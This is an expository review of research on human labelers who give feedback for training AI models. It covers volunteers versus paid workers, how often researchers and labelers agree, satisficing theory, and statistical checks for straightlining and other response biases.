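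A bigger change would be to ask for a different kind of feedback. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds, in the experiment that Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues regarded as the closest evidence on engagement. Twenty people with no knowledge of machine learning helped a simulated agent learn a task. Ten graded what the agent had just done, and the other ten suggested what it should do next.

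People who suggested actions gave more and better advice and stayed longer, and each suggestion contained more information than a right-or-wrong judgment. If an agent can choose between eight actions, naming the best one provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, while saying whether the last action was right provides one. A preference label between two answers also provides at most one bit.

Bignold and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became bored and frustrated when a learning agent kept asking them questions, and some said they had started to "turn their brain off". Preference labeling is much closer to answering a stream of questions than to teaching. To keep labelers engaged, developers could let them rewrite bad answers instead of only ranking them.

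That is a lot to infer from 20 people, though. Suggesting an action and grading one are different tasks, so a difference in accuracy doesn't show which group tried harder. The people who made suggestions also thought the agent was better at following their advice, and may have kept going because they could see it respond. Someone who rewrites chatbot answers for a contracting firm may never see the model improve. Rewriting answers also takes more time and knowledge than choosing between them, so a tired labeler might like it less.

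### The case for games

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* that developers rely too much on pay. In their account, new workers on a platform have some interest in the tasks as well as the money, but the payments gradually crowd out that interest. Platforms respond with stronger incentives and tighter control, which reduce interest further, and workers concentrate on finishing quickly. Splitting the work into tiny, repetitive tasks makes this worse because workers lose sight of what the work is for. Eventually they take shortcuts, such as having a chatbot answer for them.

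In a 1973 experiment, Lepper and colleagues studied preschool children who liked to draw. They promised some of the children a reward for drawing, gave others a reward as a surprise and gave the rest nothing. The children who had expected a reward later spent less of their free time drawing. The drawings they had made for the reward were also rated slightly lower in quality than the other children's. This second result is more relevant to labeling because it concerns the work people do while they expect a reward.

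Santy and colleagues contrast paid platforms with Wikipedia and Reddit, where people produce good material for free, and propose that developers collect more data through games. Their main precedent is the ESP Game, which Luis von Ahn introduced in 2004. Two players who couldn't communicate saw the same picture and tried to type the same word. The easiest way to agree was to describe what was in the picture, so players produced millions of image labels.

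The experiments with crowdworkers support only part of this argument. Chandler and Kapelner found that people do more work when they know it has a purpose, which fits the claim that tiny tasks without context are demotivating. But those workers cared what the work was for even though they were paid, as did the paid workers who became more accurate when they thought they were helping a charity.

None of these experiments followed people long enough to test the central claim, that interest declines over months of paid work. It may be true of someone who starts labeling out of curiosity about AI, even if not of crowdworkers who only ever wanted the money.

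Shortcuts aren't good evidence of lost interest either, since a piece rate rewards them however interesting the work is. If a chatbot is cheap and the client can't tell its answers from a person's, labelers have a reason to use it from their first day.

The comparison with Wikipedia has the same problem as the one with LabintheWild, because people choose whether to contribute and what to write about, while a developer usually needs judgments on particular questions. Someone who enjoys correcting an article on steam locomotives might not volunteer to compare two summaries of an insurance contract.

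Santy and colleagues also define good data partly by how natural it is, meaning how closely it reflects what people do in ordinary life. This makes sense for conversation, but it is a doubtful standard for judging answers, because people naturally skim and may like a confident answer without checking it. A developer who wants to know whether the answer is true needs someone to take the less natural step of checking it.

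### Robots and candy

*RoboCrowd* (Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) shows both the benefits and the problems of a playful system. The researchers put a pair of robot arms in a university café for two weeks and let people use them to pick up candy, which they could keep. The interface had points and a leaderboard. 231 people volunteered, and the researchers used recordings of their movements to train robots.

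For several days, people could get the same kind of candy from an open bin or a zipped plastic bag. They spent about four times as long on the bag. This is partly because opening a bag takes longer, but people evidently didn't mind doing something harder for the same reward. People who looked at the leaderboard gave more demonstrations, and slightly better ones, although competitive or skillful people may have been more likely to look at it.

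But people who come to play don't always do what the researchers need. Users spent 36% of their time on free play, such as trying to unwrap the candy with the robot. Their attempts at the tasks were often clumsy, and they sometimes grabbed several pieces at once. Robots trained on a mix of these recordings and expert demonstrations did worse on four of the six tasks than robots trained on the expert demonstrations alone. On the most affected task, dispensing jelly beans into a cup, the average score fell from 49 to 9 out of 100.

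The volunteers' data was more useful as a first stage of training. Robots that trained on the mixture and then on expert demonstrations alone did better than the expert-only robots on four of the six tasks. A developer might similarly train on feedback from enthusiastic amateurs first, then on a smaller number of careful labels. But the volunteers' main weakness was inexperience, which enthusiasm could not fix in a few minutes.

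Santy and colleagues acknowledge that games are hard to design and that they know of no lasting effort to collect machine learning data through them. They think contributors deserve a share of the value they create, but worry that people who expect payment will lose interest in the game. They suggest rewarding people afterward. That would work best the first time, because once players hear about the payment, they will expect it.

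### The cost of relying on volunteers

More than 13,000 volunteers helped to create training data for OpenAssistant, a chatbot project that the German nonprofit LAION started in 2022, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). So a project can recruit unpaid people for this work on a large scale, at least when many of them find the project exciting.

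It is harder to get volunteers than paid workers to do a particular job by a particular date. A company that needs 5,000 comparisons of tax advice by Friday can raise the rate until enough people accept, but it can't make volunteers interested in tax. The unpaid conditions in Rogstadius and colleagues' study were left unfinished, which suggests that even a good cause may not attract enough people on a site where everyone else is offering money. Public interest in a project can also fade, while a developer may need feedback on every new model.

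Volunteers may also be unrepresentative of the people who will use the model. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports a survey of the project's contributors. The respondents varied in education and knowledge of AI, but they were overwhelmingly male. More than 95% said they were glad they had contributed, and about 40% had never worked on an open-source project before.

Only 270 people answered the survey, about 2% of the number who contributed. The team announced it on the project's channel on Discord, a chat platform, and warned that this favored active members. People who had lost interest were less likely to see it, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of how the average volunteer felt.

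A skewed group of labelers matters more for preferences than for facts. Men and women should count the same number of cells in an image, but they may disagree about whether a joke is offensive. If a model learns mainly from young men who like open-source software, more careful labeling will make it match their tastes more closely. A paid platform can set quotas for age, sex or country and raise the rate for groups that are hard to recruit, but volunteers largely select themselves. Those who vote on public chatbot comparison sites also may not share the OpenAssistant contributors' interest in the result.

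## Do researchers give better feedback than paid labelers?

Researchers' labels have sometimes looked better than paid labelers', but motive isn't the only difference between the two groups. When OpenAI trained and supervised paid labelers closely, the labelers agreed with its researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Unlike most paid labelers, researchers may want a system to succeed and so judge it too kindly.

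### Researchers and contractors in an early experiment

Christiano and colleagues had both contractors and researchers compare short video clips, and used the comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari players. Contractors labeled nearly all of the standard tasks. They read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and knew nothing about the training method. One researcher labeled two of the eight robotics tasks because time was short, although Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues mention only one such task. The researchers also labeled three behaviors they had chosen themselves, including a backflip that a simulated robot learned from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

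We can't tell from this who gave better feedback, because the researchers and the contractors never labeled the same task, and some movements are easier to judge than others. The team also trained with human labels only once per task, so a good or bad result could have been luck.

The standard tasks had built-in scores, so the team could compare people's labels with those of a program that always chose the higher-scoring clip. Human labels ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on one task where they were more useful, apparently because the instructions told people to favor a robot that was standing upright. On another task, progress was irregular because a contractor didn't keep to the usual schedule. Differences like these could easily hide any effect of motive.

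### How often researchers and labelers agree

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, choose the happiest of four story continuations in one task and the best of four summaries of a Reddit post in another. Two of the researchers later labeled a sample of the same comparisons.

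The paper gives two different sets of figures for how often researchers agreed with labelers. In the main text, they agreed 38% of the time on the stories and 46% on the summaries, and Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues repeat these figures. But a more detailed table in the appendix lists these as the rates at which labelers agreed with each other, and lists researcher-labeler agreement as 44% on the stories and 38% on the summaries. The two researchers agreed with each other 62% of the time on the stories and 61% on the summaries, much more often than they agreed with labelers by either set of figures.

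These numbers look low partly because there were four options. Someone who chose at random would match a researcher 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are only two options. To correct for this roughly, suppose that a labeler reaches the researcher's answer by judgment in a share s of cases and guesses in the rest. With n options,

agreement = s + (1 − s) / n

If agreement is 44% with four options, s is about 25%.

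Ziegler and colleagues thought the labelers had been judging something different from what the researchers wanted. Labelers liked summaries that copied whole sentences from the original, and they preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers point out that checking for copying is very easy, so labelers who mainly did that could work quickly.

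Favoring copied sentences may have been a shortcut, but it was also a reasonable reading of the instructions, which told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model and found that 26 were accurate for the model that copied, compared with 8 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

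### What changed when OpenAI supervised labelers more closely

Several of the same researchers later tried a different approach in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They first compared many summaries themselves to understand the task, then recruited labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies. They paid the labelers by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed.

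New labelers went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They answered questions in a chat room, held office hours, and sometimes had video calls with labelers to discuss disagreements. They also fired the lowest-performing labelers.

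The earlier project needed labels quickly, while the model was training, so a bad labeler's work could be in use before anyone noticed. The new project collected labels in large batches, which left time to check them.

The table shows how often people agreed in the two projects. The figures in parentheses are s, which excludes agreement by chance.

| Task | Matches expected from guessing | Researcher and labeler | Two researchers |
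|---|---|---|---|
| Happiest of four story continuations (Ziegler and colleagues) | 25% | 44% (25%) | 62% (49%) |
| Best of four summaries (Ziegler and colleagues) | 25% | 38% (17%) | 61% (48%) |
| Better of two summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | 50% | 77% (54%) | 73% (46%) |

After this correction, researchers agreed with each other about equally often in both projects, while their agreement with labelers on summaries rose from 17% to 54%. The comparison is rough because the summaries came from different models and the second project left out cases where either person had no preference.

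The labelers' 77% doesn't mean they understood the task better than the researchers. Given the margins of error, the 4-point gap could be chance, and agreement across the whole training set was about 73%. Firing people who disagree also raises agreement among those who remain. Still, being paid didn't stop these labelers from matching the researchers. Their motives may also have changed, since people might take more care for a researcher they have talked to than for an anonymous client.

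Discussion also greatly increased agreement among the researchers. Their agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, but reached about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. They presumably cared about the project just as much before these discussions.

*BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset for training safer chatbots, used 70 full-time crowdworkers, who at first often disagreed with the researchers about what made an answer harmless. The researchers decided that their own criteria had been too simple. After they revised the criteria, agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%. Over two months, it rose from 60–70% to around 90%.

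### When nobody agrees much

Anthropic, by contrast, chose crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the AI, without checking whether they agreed with its researchers. It later found that the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time when choosing between two options, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Corrected for chance as before, that is about 26%.

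Other people who judged examples from this dataset didn't agree much either, so careless crowdworkers may not be to blame. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) gave 720 of the comparisons to 33 students on a graduate computer science course, after an hour of training. Two students judged each comparison and could choose either answer or neither. They made the same choice 59% of the time.

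Chance agreement is harder to work out here because the options weren't equally popular. Students chose the first answer 43% of the time, the second 37% and neither 20%. Two people who chose at random in these proportions would agree

0.43² + 0.37² + 0.20² ≈ 36%

of the time. The students did better than that, and they picked opposite answers in only 19% of cases. But they weren't very consistent with themselves. When they scored each answer separately, the scores implied the same preference as their direct choice only 60% of the time.

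Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately didn't define a good answer, so the students may have judged by different standards. Some may also have rushed to finish their coursework. Even so, the results suggest that much of the disagreement in Anthropic's data came from the question rather than the crowdworkers' motives.

### Crowdworkers and English teachers

Comparing two groups of paid people is another way to separate expertise from payment. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) asked crowdworkers and three English teachers to rate short stories from 1 to 5. People had written 200 of the stories, and GPT-2, an early language model, another 200. Crowdworkers earned 20 cents a story, which the researchers expected to come to at least $14 an hour, and the teachers earned about $20 an hour.

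The teachers noticed that GPT-2's stories often wandered off the subject. For relevance to the writing prompt, they gave the human-written stories an average of 3.8 and GPT-2's stories 2.5. Crowdworkers who saw only one kind of story gave the two kinds similar scores, with averages between 3.5 and 3.7 on different days for human-written stories and 3.4 for GPT-2's.

Many crowdworkers can't have read the stories properly. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. One worker took a median of 13 seconds to read a story of up to 150 words and give it four ratings. But the average crowdworker spent longer on a human-written story than the average teacher did, at 135 seconds compared with 70. The crowdworkers' average is unreliable, because they often accepted several tasks, waited, and submitted them all together. Even so, we can't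 attribute the teachers' better ratings simply to spending more time.

Practice may explain some of the difference. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale, while most crowdworkers rated only one or two. When Karpinska and colleagues showed new crowdworkers a human-written story next to one by GPT-2, the workers gave the human-written stories an average of 3.5 for relevance and the GPT-2 stories 2.7. These workers had no obvious reason to care more than the others, but they could compare the two stories.

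The first three teachers came from the researchers' personal networks and might have tried harder as a favor. To check whether other people could repeat the study, the researchers hired three certified teachers on Upwork, who gave similar results. This makes it unlikely that the first group's results came from personal loyalty, and more likely that they came from expertise. Ratings for 200 stories cost $144 from crowdworkers, $187.50 from the first group of teachers and $262.50 from the second.

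Experts still make careless mistakes. Two of the teachers later re-rated the stories they had disagreed about most. In about 20% of cases, one of them disagreed with their own earlier rating.

### More recent comparisons

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, includes an informal comparison between developers and paid labelers. Its developers used OpenAI's o3 model to score assistants' answers, then paid 468 workers on Prolific to judge 900 of the same answers. Agreement was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. o3's agreement with the workers' average was 0.58, compared with 0.32 for individual workers against the average of the others.

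When the developers reviewed disagreements between o3 and the workers, they tended to side with o3. They suggested that the workers may have known too little about the subject or spent too little time on it. But the developers had already chosen o3 as the judge for their test, so they had a reason to hope it was right.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar gap in sorting texts into categories. Crowdworkers agreed with human coders less often than the coders agreed with each other, on both reliable and less reliable tasks. The coders may have cared more, but coders also tend to get more training and practice than crowdworkers.

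### Judging your own system

Ziegler and colleagues regularly checked their models by labeling the results themselves, because they knew they would try to do it honestly. But they were "epistemically uneasy" about reporting these numbers, since they didn't think readers should have to rely on their judgments of their own models. They published only the check of whether summaries were accurate.

Favoritism can do more damage than carelessness when a developer compares two models. Suppose the models are equally good. Labelers who choose at random will prefer each about 50% of the time. Now suppose researchers favor their own model in 20% of comparisons and choose fairly in the rest. They will prefer it

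20% + (80% / 2) = 60%

of the time. Collecting more labels won't fix this, and will only make the false result look more certain.

Researchers' bias toward their own model matters less for training data when both answers come from the same model, as they did in much of Ziegler and colleagues' work. But researchers may still favor answers that fit their ideas about how the model should behave, for example that it should be brief.

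Medical researchers have a similar problem when a doctor who believes in a treatment assesses the patients who received it. They often blind the assessor, who then doesn't know which patients received which treatment. AI researchers can do the same by hiding which model wrote each answer. *SHARD* (2026), which describes a safety-training method, did this when it asked crowdworkers to compare answers from before and after training.

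Blinding also makes the teachers' ratings of stories more convincing, because they didn't know that a model had written half of them. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) had other teachers rate stories by people and GPT-2, also without telling them who the writers were. These teachers saw GPT-2's stories first, and a further group saw both kinds in random order. Even in random order, the teachers clearly preferred the human-written stories on everything except grammar, so neither prejudice against machines nor the order is likely to explain their preference.

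Researchers who built the model are harder to blind than paid labelers, because they may recognize its style. Stiennon and colleagues' trained models wrote longer summaries than the human-written ones they were compared with, so a researcher who knew this could often have guessed which summary came from a model.

Paid outsiders have an advantage here, especially if they don't know what the researchers hope to find. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), a study of whether rewording a question changes how well language models do, paid three undergraduates to judge answers without telling them the paper's topic. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) used 46 outside contractors with degrees in the relevant subjects, at $35 an hour. A separate team recruited them and handled all contact with them. That team could exclude a contractor only for reasons such as failing attention checks, so the researchers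 couldn't drop people whose judgments were inconvenient.

### What makes a label better

Whether researchers give better feedback also depends on what the feedback is for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto describes three roles for labelers. They may extend the designers' own judgment, or they may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. They may also have authority as representatives of the public, in which case the designers should follow the labelers' decision even if they disagree with it.

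Coyne suggests that the role of labelers should depend on the question. Designers can decide for themselves whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, so labelers should apply the designers' preference. Labelers provide evidence about facts when they check a medication dosage, and about community standards when they judge whether repeating a word from a popular song is offensive. For politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, Coyne thinks a representative group should have the authority to decide.

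Agreement with researchers is a good measure of quality mainly when the labelers' job is to apply the researchers' judgment to more examples. If a pharmacist and a machine learning researcher disagree about a dosage, the pharmacist is probably right. If a developer wants to know what the public finds offensive, removing labelers who disagree with the researchers would remove some of the opinions the developer wants.

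The two agreement rates mean different things because the projects had different goals. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were good "according to our judgments", so labelers' 77% agreement with the researchers was a success by that standard. Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the variety of their views, so their 63% agreement with the researchers could reflect poor work, reasonable differences of opinion or both.

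Coyne also thinks vague instructions may partly explain why labelers often disagree. OpenAI told labelers to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but a labeler might not know whether to apply the company's standard, the public's or their own.

Motivation can matter in all three roles, because a random click doesn't express the designers' view, a fact or the labeler's own opinion. But a developer who wants independent opinions needs to check for care without penalizing disagreement, for example by repeating a comparison with the responses in the opposite order and seeing whether labelers choose the same one.

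### Separating motive from expertise

An experimenter could isolate the effect of motive by comparing how well the same researchers label for their own project and for someone else's. Suppose two teams are each building a model that summarizes articles. Everyone labels pairs of summaries for both projects, with the same instructions and hourly pay. They know which project will use their labels, but not which model wrote each summary. In some pairs, the experimenter has put a factual error into one summary, so the right answer doesn't depend on either team's taste.

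Assume that a team's accuracy is the sum of its skill, how easy the project's comparisons are, and a benefit m from working on its own project. Then

m = ½ × [(A's accuracy on A − A's accuracy on B) + (B's accuracy on B − B's accuracy on A)]

The differences in skill and difficulty cancel out. For example, team A might get 86% right on its own project and 80% on B's, while team B gets 82% right on its own and 84% on A's. Then m is (6 − 2) / 2, or 2 percentage points.

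Paid labelers with no connection to either project would label the same comparisons. The gap between them and researchers labeling for the other team's project would show roughly how much expertise adds, since neither group has a stake in the result. The value of m would still include some benefit from researchers knowing their own project well, although the shared instructions and planted errors should keep this small.

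The experimenter could also test for favoritism by giving the researchers summaries without planted errors and telling a random half of the researchers which model wrote each summary. If that half chose their own model's summaries more often than the other half did, the difference would show how much knowing the source had influenced them.

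## How does weak motivation turn into straightlining and other response biases?

Weak motivation can produce response biases because answering a question well takes several mental steps, and people who don't care about the result may skip some of them and answer out of habit. In Germany, straightlining was about twice as common in survey panels that anyone could join to earn money as in panels that invited people at random. But rewards for answering a survey have rarely increased straightlining.

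### From question to answer

Psychologists usually divide the process of answering a question into four steps. Suppose a labeler has to rate the accuracy of a summary from 1 to 7:

1. Understanding: the labeler works out what "accuracy" covers, such as whether leaving out an important fact counts against the summary.
2. Recall: the labeler remembers what the article said, or goes back and looks.
3. Judgment: the labeler weighs what they found, for example one wrong number against four correct sentences.
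4. Choosing a response: the labeler decides whether that deserves a 4 or a 5.

Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing in 1956, and Jon Krosnick later helped bring it into survey research. In *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), Krosnick described two forms. In weak satisficing, people search their memories and form a judgment, but incompletely. A labeler might skim the article and settle for the first summary that seems fine. In strong satisficing, people skip both steps, as when a labeler gives every summary a 6 without opening the article.

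Krosnick thought that people take these shortcuts more often when a task is difficult, and less often when they are able and motivated. Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, write the theory as

likelihood of satisficing = (a₁ × task difficulty) / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are weights. Because motivation is in the denominator, losing it matters more on hard tasks. Set the weights to 1 and suppose a labeler has an ability of 2. If motivation falls from 2 to 1 on a task with a difficulty of 1, the result rises from 0.25 to 0.5. On a task with a difficulty of 3, it rises from 0.75 to 1.5. The last figure can't be a probability, so the formula is only a way of saying which situations should produce more shortcuts.

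If the theory is right, a bored labeler may sort pictures of cats and dogs almost as well as a keen one, but do much worse at comparing two long answers about contract law. The theory also implies that shortcuts alone don't prove a labeler is unmotivated, because someone who cares but can't follow the legal argument may take the same shortcuts.

### Shortcuts in feedback work

In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that labeling is similar enough to answering a survey that the same response biases are likely to appear. Both usually involve reading something and choosing from a fixed set of answers. The main difference is that a survey ends after the last question, while labelers often see hundreds of similar items and continue until they choose to stop.

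| Habit | Example in feedback work | A way to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Straightlining | Rating every answer 6 for accuracy, tone and completeness | Measure how much the ratings vary |
| Always choosing one side | Picking the left-hand answer without reading either | Count left and right choices when placement is random |
| Favoring the first or last option | Settling for the first acceptable answer, or the one read most recently | Show the same answers in a different order |
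| Agreeing (acquiescence) | Saying yes when asked whether an answer is helpful | Also ask whether it is unhelpful |
| Choosing the midpoint or a tie | Marking two answers "about equal" to avoid comparing them | Compare with other labelers' ties on the same items |
| Speeding | Judging two long answers in five seconds | Compare the time spent with the length of the text |
| Choosing at random | Clicking either answer to reach the next task | Repeat some comparisons |
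| Avoiding follow-up questions | Reporting no harmful content because a "yes" opens a longer form | Remove the follow-up questions for some labelers |

Strong satisficing is the most likely cause of straightlining and random clicking, since people can do both without reading anything. But Cole, Sarraf and Wang (2015) point out in *Does use of survey incentives degrade data quality?* that someone may consider each question carefully and still give the same response to all of them. A labeler who sees five equally good summaries should give them the same rating, and so should one who sees five blank answers caused by a software fault.

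Careful people can also look as though they are choosing at random. *Survey and Response Quality*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes satisficing from probability matching, in which people choose an option about as often as they think it is right. Suppose a labeler is 70% sure that answer A is better, and so picks A 70% of the time. If the comparison appears twice, the chance that the two choices match is

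0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

which isn't much better than the 50% expected from someone flipping a coin, although this labeler has read both answers and formed a view.

Order can influence attentive labelers too. A very hateful post may make the next one seem mild, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Someone who reads two long answers with equal care may remember the second one better. A labeler who takes the trouble to reread the first answer before choosing should be less prone to these effects.

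People's tendency to agree depends partly on personality and culture. *Survey and Response Quality* describes a study of consumers in 11 European Union countries, which found that some people consistently tend to agree and others to choose the ends of a scale. These tendencies can make comparisons between countries misleading. For example, a client comparing labelers from two countries might mistake a difference in politeness for a difference in effort.

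It is also not always clear which participants agree with whatever they read. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein reanalyzed an experiment on belief in conspiracy theories and found, oddly, that people with postgraduate degrees seemed the most likely to do so. They present this as a warning about poor online data. One possible explanation is that careless participants tick boxes at random, including the one for a postgraduate degree. If the sample has few real postgraduates, careless participants could make up much of that group.

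Ties are often honest too, because some pairs of answers are about equally good. Labelers don't seem especially eager to use such options to avoid work. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment that gave half of the labelers a "don't know" button. Fewer than 3% used it, and it didn't change the overall distribution of labels. In another study, labelers could flag items they were unsure about. They flagged the kinds of text that were also difficult for a trained model more often, so their uncertainty contained some information about the task.

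But "don't know" is an unusually visible way to avoid a question, and labelers who fear having their work rejected may prefer to guess. If so, the low figure doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

Avoiding follow-up questions, which survey researchers call motivated misreporting, is easier to attribute to motivation. Someone who says they bought a coat last month may then have to answer five questions about the coat, and after a few rounds of this they learn to say no. This takes some attention, because people have to notice which answer leads to more work. A labeler could read a chatbot's answer carefully, recognize that it is harmful, and still mark it harmless to avoid selecting a category of harm and writing an explanation.

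That makes the bias especially troublesome for safety data. If the extra questions appear only when a labeler reports a problem, the labelers who want to finish quickly will all report too few problems.

### Measuring a habit

A common way to look for straightlining is the differentiation index:

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Here k is the number of response options, and each p is the share of a labeler's ratings that went to one option. The index is the chance that two of the labeler's ratings, drawn at random with replacement, are different.

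Suppose three labelers each rate ten answers from 1 to 5. One gives a 4 every time, so the index is 1 − 1² = 0. Another uses every rating twice, and the index is 1 − 5 × 0.2² = 0.8, the highest possible value with five options. The remaining labeler gives six 4s, three 5s and one 3, which produces

1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54

Someone who clicks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and then starts again gets the highest possible index, 0.8, without reading a word. A careful labeler can also get a low index, so it helps to compare people who rated the same answers. If everyone else scored about 0.6 on a batch, a labeler with 0 deserves a closer look. If everyone scored about 0.1, the answers were probably very similar.

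Researchers also define straightlining in different ways, so their rates are hard to compare. Anson (2024), in *Does exposure to political content drive survey satisficing?*, measured it as the share of a person's answers that were identical. *Incentive impact on data quality, sample composition and respondents' topic interest*, a study of utility customers, used the share of grids in which a person gave the same answer to every item. Someone who gave eight 4s and one 5 in a grid of nine would score high on Anson's measure but wouldn't count as a straightliner on the other.

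For choices between two answers, the longest run on one side is useful. If the software places answers at random, a careful labeler should choose the left one about half of the time, and the chance of ten left choices in a row is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001

This is the chance for one particular set of ten. A run of ten lefts could start at hundreds of points in 500 comparisons, so the probability that a careful labeler produces at least one is about 21%. In a team of 1,000 careful labelers, about 200 would have such a run, and firing them all for it would be a serious mistake. A run of 20 is much stronger evidence of straightlining, since only about one careful labeler in 4,000 would produce one in 500 comparisons.

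Checking for long runs of the same answer can miss labelers who are careless only some of the time. If a labeler picks the left-hand answer without reading in 20% of 500 comparisons and judges the rest fairly, they will choose the left about 300 times (60%), without necessarily producing a long run. A careful labeler would choose it about 250 times, with a standard deviation of about 11, and would reach 300 by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

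A client can measure a labeler's tendency to agree by asking opposite questions about the same answer. Suppose a labeler sees 40 pairs of questions, such as "Is this answer accurate?" and "Does this answer contain mistakes?" If they say yes to both in 12 pairs and no to both in 2, their net tendency to agree is (12 − 2) / 40, or 25 percentage points. The questions have to be true opposites. Asking whether an answer is helpful and whether it is harmful wouldn't work, because it can be both.

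Speed is the easiest habit to record, but also to misread. The crowdworker in Karpinska and colleagues' study who typically spent 13 seconds on a story would have had to read the longest ones at nearly 700 words a minute, with no time left to rate them. That is good evidence of carelessness, but someone who judges two short answers in eight seconds may just read fast or know the subject well. Zhang and Conrad found in 2014 that people who rush through surveys also straightline more, so a client can be more confident that a labeler is being careless when both signs appear.

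### How well the theory holds up

Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 articles on satisficing, published between 1987 and 2015. Of the 57 that examined motivation, 39 reported that it had a statistically significant effect. Most of these articles measured motivation by signs such as whether the topic was personally important to the respondent (15 articles), whether the respondent thought the survey was worthwhile (10) or how long the interview lasted (9), rather than by whether people wanted money or were interested in the task. Only four examined incentives.

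The results are weaker for straightlining than for some other habits. The reviewers counted how many articles found more of each habit where the theory predicted it, and how many found less. These counts combine the effects of difficulty, ability and motivation, and an article could appear in both columns:

| Habit | Articles that studied it | Result as predicted | Opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|
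| Favoring the first or last option | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| Saying "don't know" | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Straightlining and similar ratings | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Agreeing | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| Choosing the middle of a scale | 25 | 9 | 2 |

Only two of the 141 articles studied random choice, the shortcut most like a labeler clicking just to get through the queue, so there was almost no evidence on it.

Counting articles is a crude way to weigh evidence, because a survey of 200 people counts as much as one of 20,000. Journals also tend to favor positive results over null ones. Sixty-four articles looked at more than one cause, so they could have tested whether difficulty, ability and motivation multiply each other's effects. Half of them reported a significant interaction. Roberts and colleagues also complain that survey researchers have shown little interest in disproving the theory. When a study finds no effect,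 researchers usually conclude that people weren't satisficing rather than that the theory is wrong.

The results for straightlining may be mixed partly because some people give the same answer to every question and mean it, which has nothing to do with effort. The same conditions can also affect one sign of carelessness and not another. Anson randomly assigned 3,600 people in the United States to answer three questions on politics or on other subjects before an unrelated set of questions. People who saw emotionally charged political questions were 3.4 percentage points more likely to fail a later attention check, but they didn't straightline significantly more. Anson expected the effect to be concentrated among people with little interest in politics, but found little support for this.

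Eckman and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Galesic and Bosnjak, which found that survey respondents take more shortcuts as a questionnaire gets longer. If labelers tire in the same way, their two-hundredth comparison in a session should be worse than their twentieth. In a 2024 experiment by Beck and colleagues, labelers were less likely to flag a tweet as hateful or offensive when it appeared later in the sequence. They may have become bored or used to offensive tweets, and the experiment couldn't separate these explanations.

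### People who join for the money

The survey evidence closest to the contrast between crowdworkers and researchers comes from online panels, whose members agree to take surveys regularly. Cornesse and Blom (2020), in *Response Quality in Nonprobability and Probability-based Online Panels*, gave the same short questionnaire to ten panels in Germany in early 2015. Three had picked people at random and invited them by telephone or in person. The other seven were commercial panels that recruited online, in an industry known for slogans such as "Take Surveys for Cash".

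The questionnaire included two grids of four questions each. Cornesse and Blom counted people as straightliners if they gave the same answer to all four questions in at least one grid. On average, 13.4% of people in the commercial panels did this, compared with 6.5% in the random panels. Every commercial panel had more straightlining than every random one, although the gap between the lowest commercial rate (10.2%) and the highest random rate (9.2%) was small.

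People in commercial panels did not seem generally less careful, since they did no worse on two other measures. They gave no proper answer to 1.2% of questions, compared with 1.6% in the random panels. Cornesse and Blom also varied the layout of two questions to test whether people were drawn to whatever option appeared in the visual middle of the list, and found no clear effect in either kind of panel.

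One possible explanation is that people who answer for money have learned which shortcuts are safe. A survey company can easily spot a skipped question, but a column of identical answers could be sincere. Someone who wants to be paid with as little effort as possible would therefore answer every question and straightline the grids. Labelers who fear that their work will be rejected have the same reason to choose shortcuts that look like finished work.

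However, the study didn't measure anyone's motives. Cornesse and Blom assumed that people in commercial panels care more about money, citing earlier surveys. In a 2006 study by Sparrow, 52% of new members of one such panel said they joined because it was "an enjoyable way to earn money", while 20% expected to be interested in the topics. In a randomly recruited Dutch panel, 15.2% gave money as their most important reason and 16.4% said contributing to science was important. Enjoyment is an intrinsic reason, so even the commercial panel's members may have had mixed motives.

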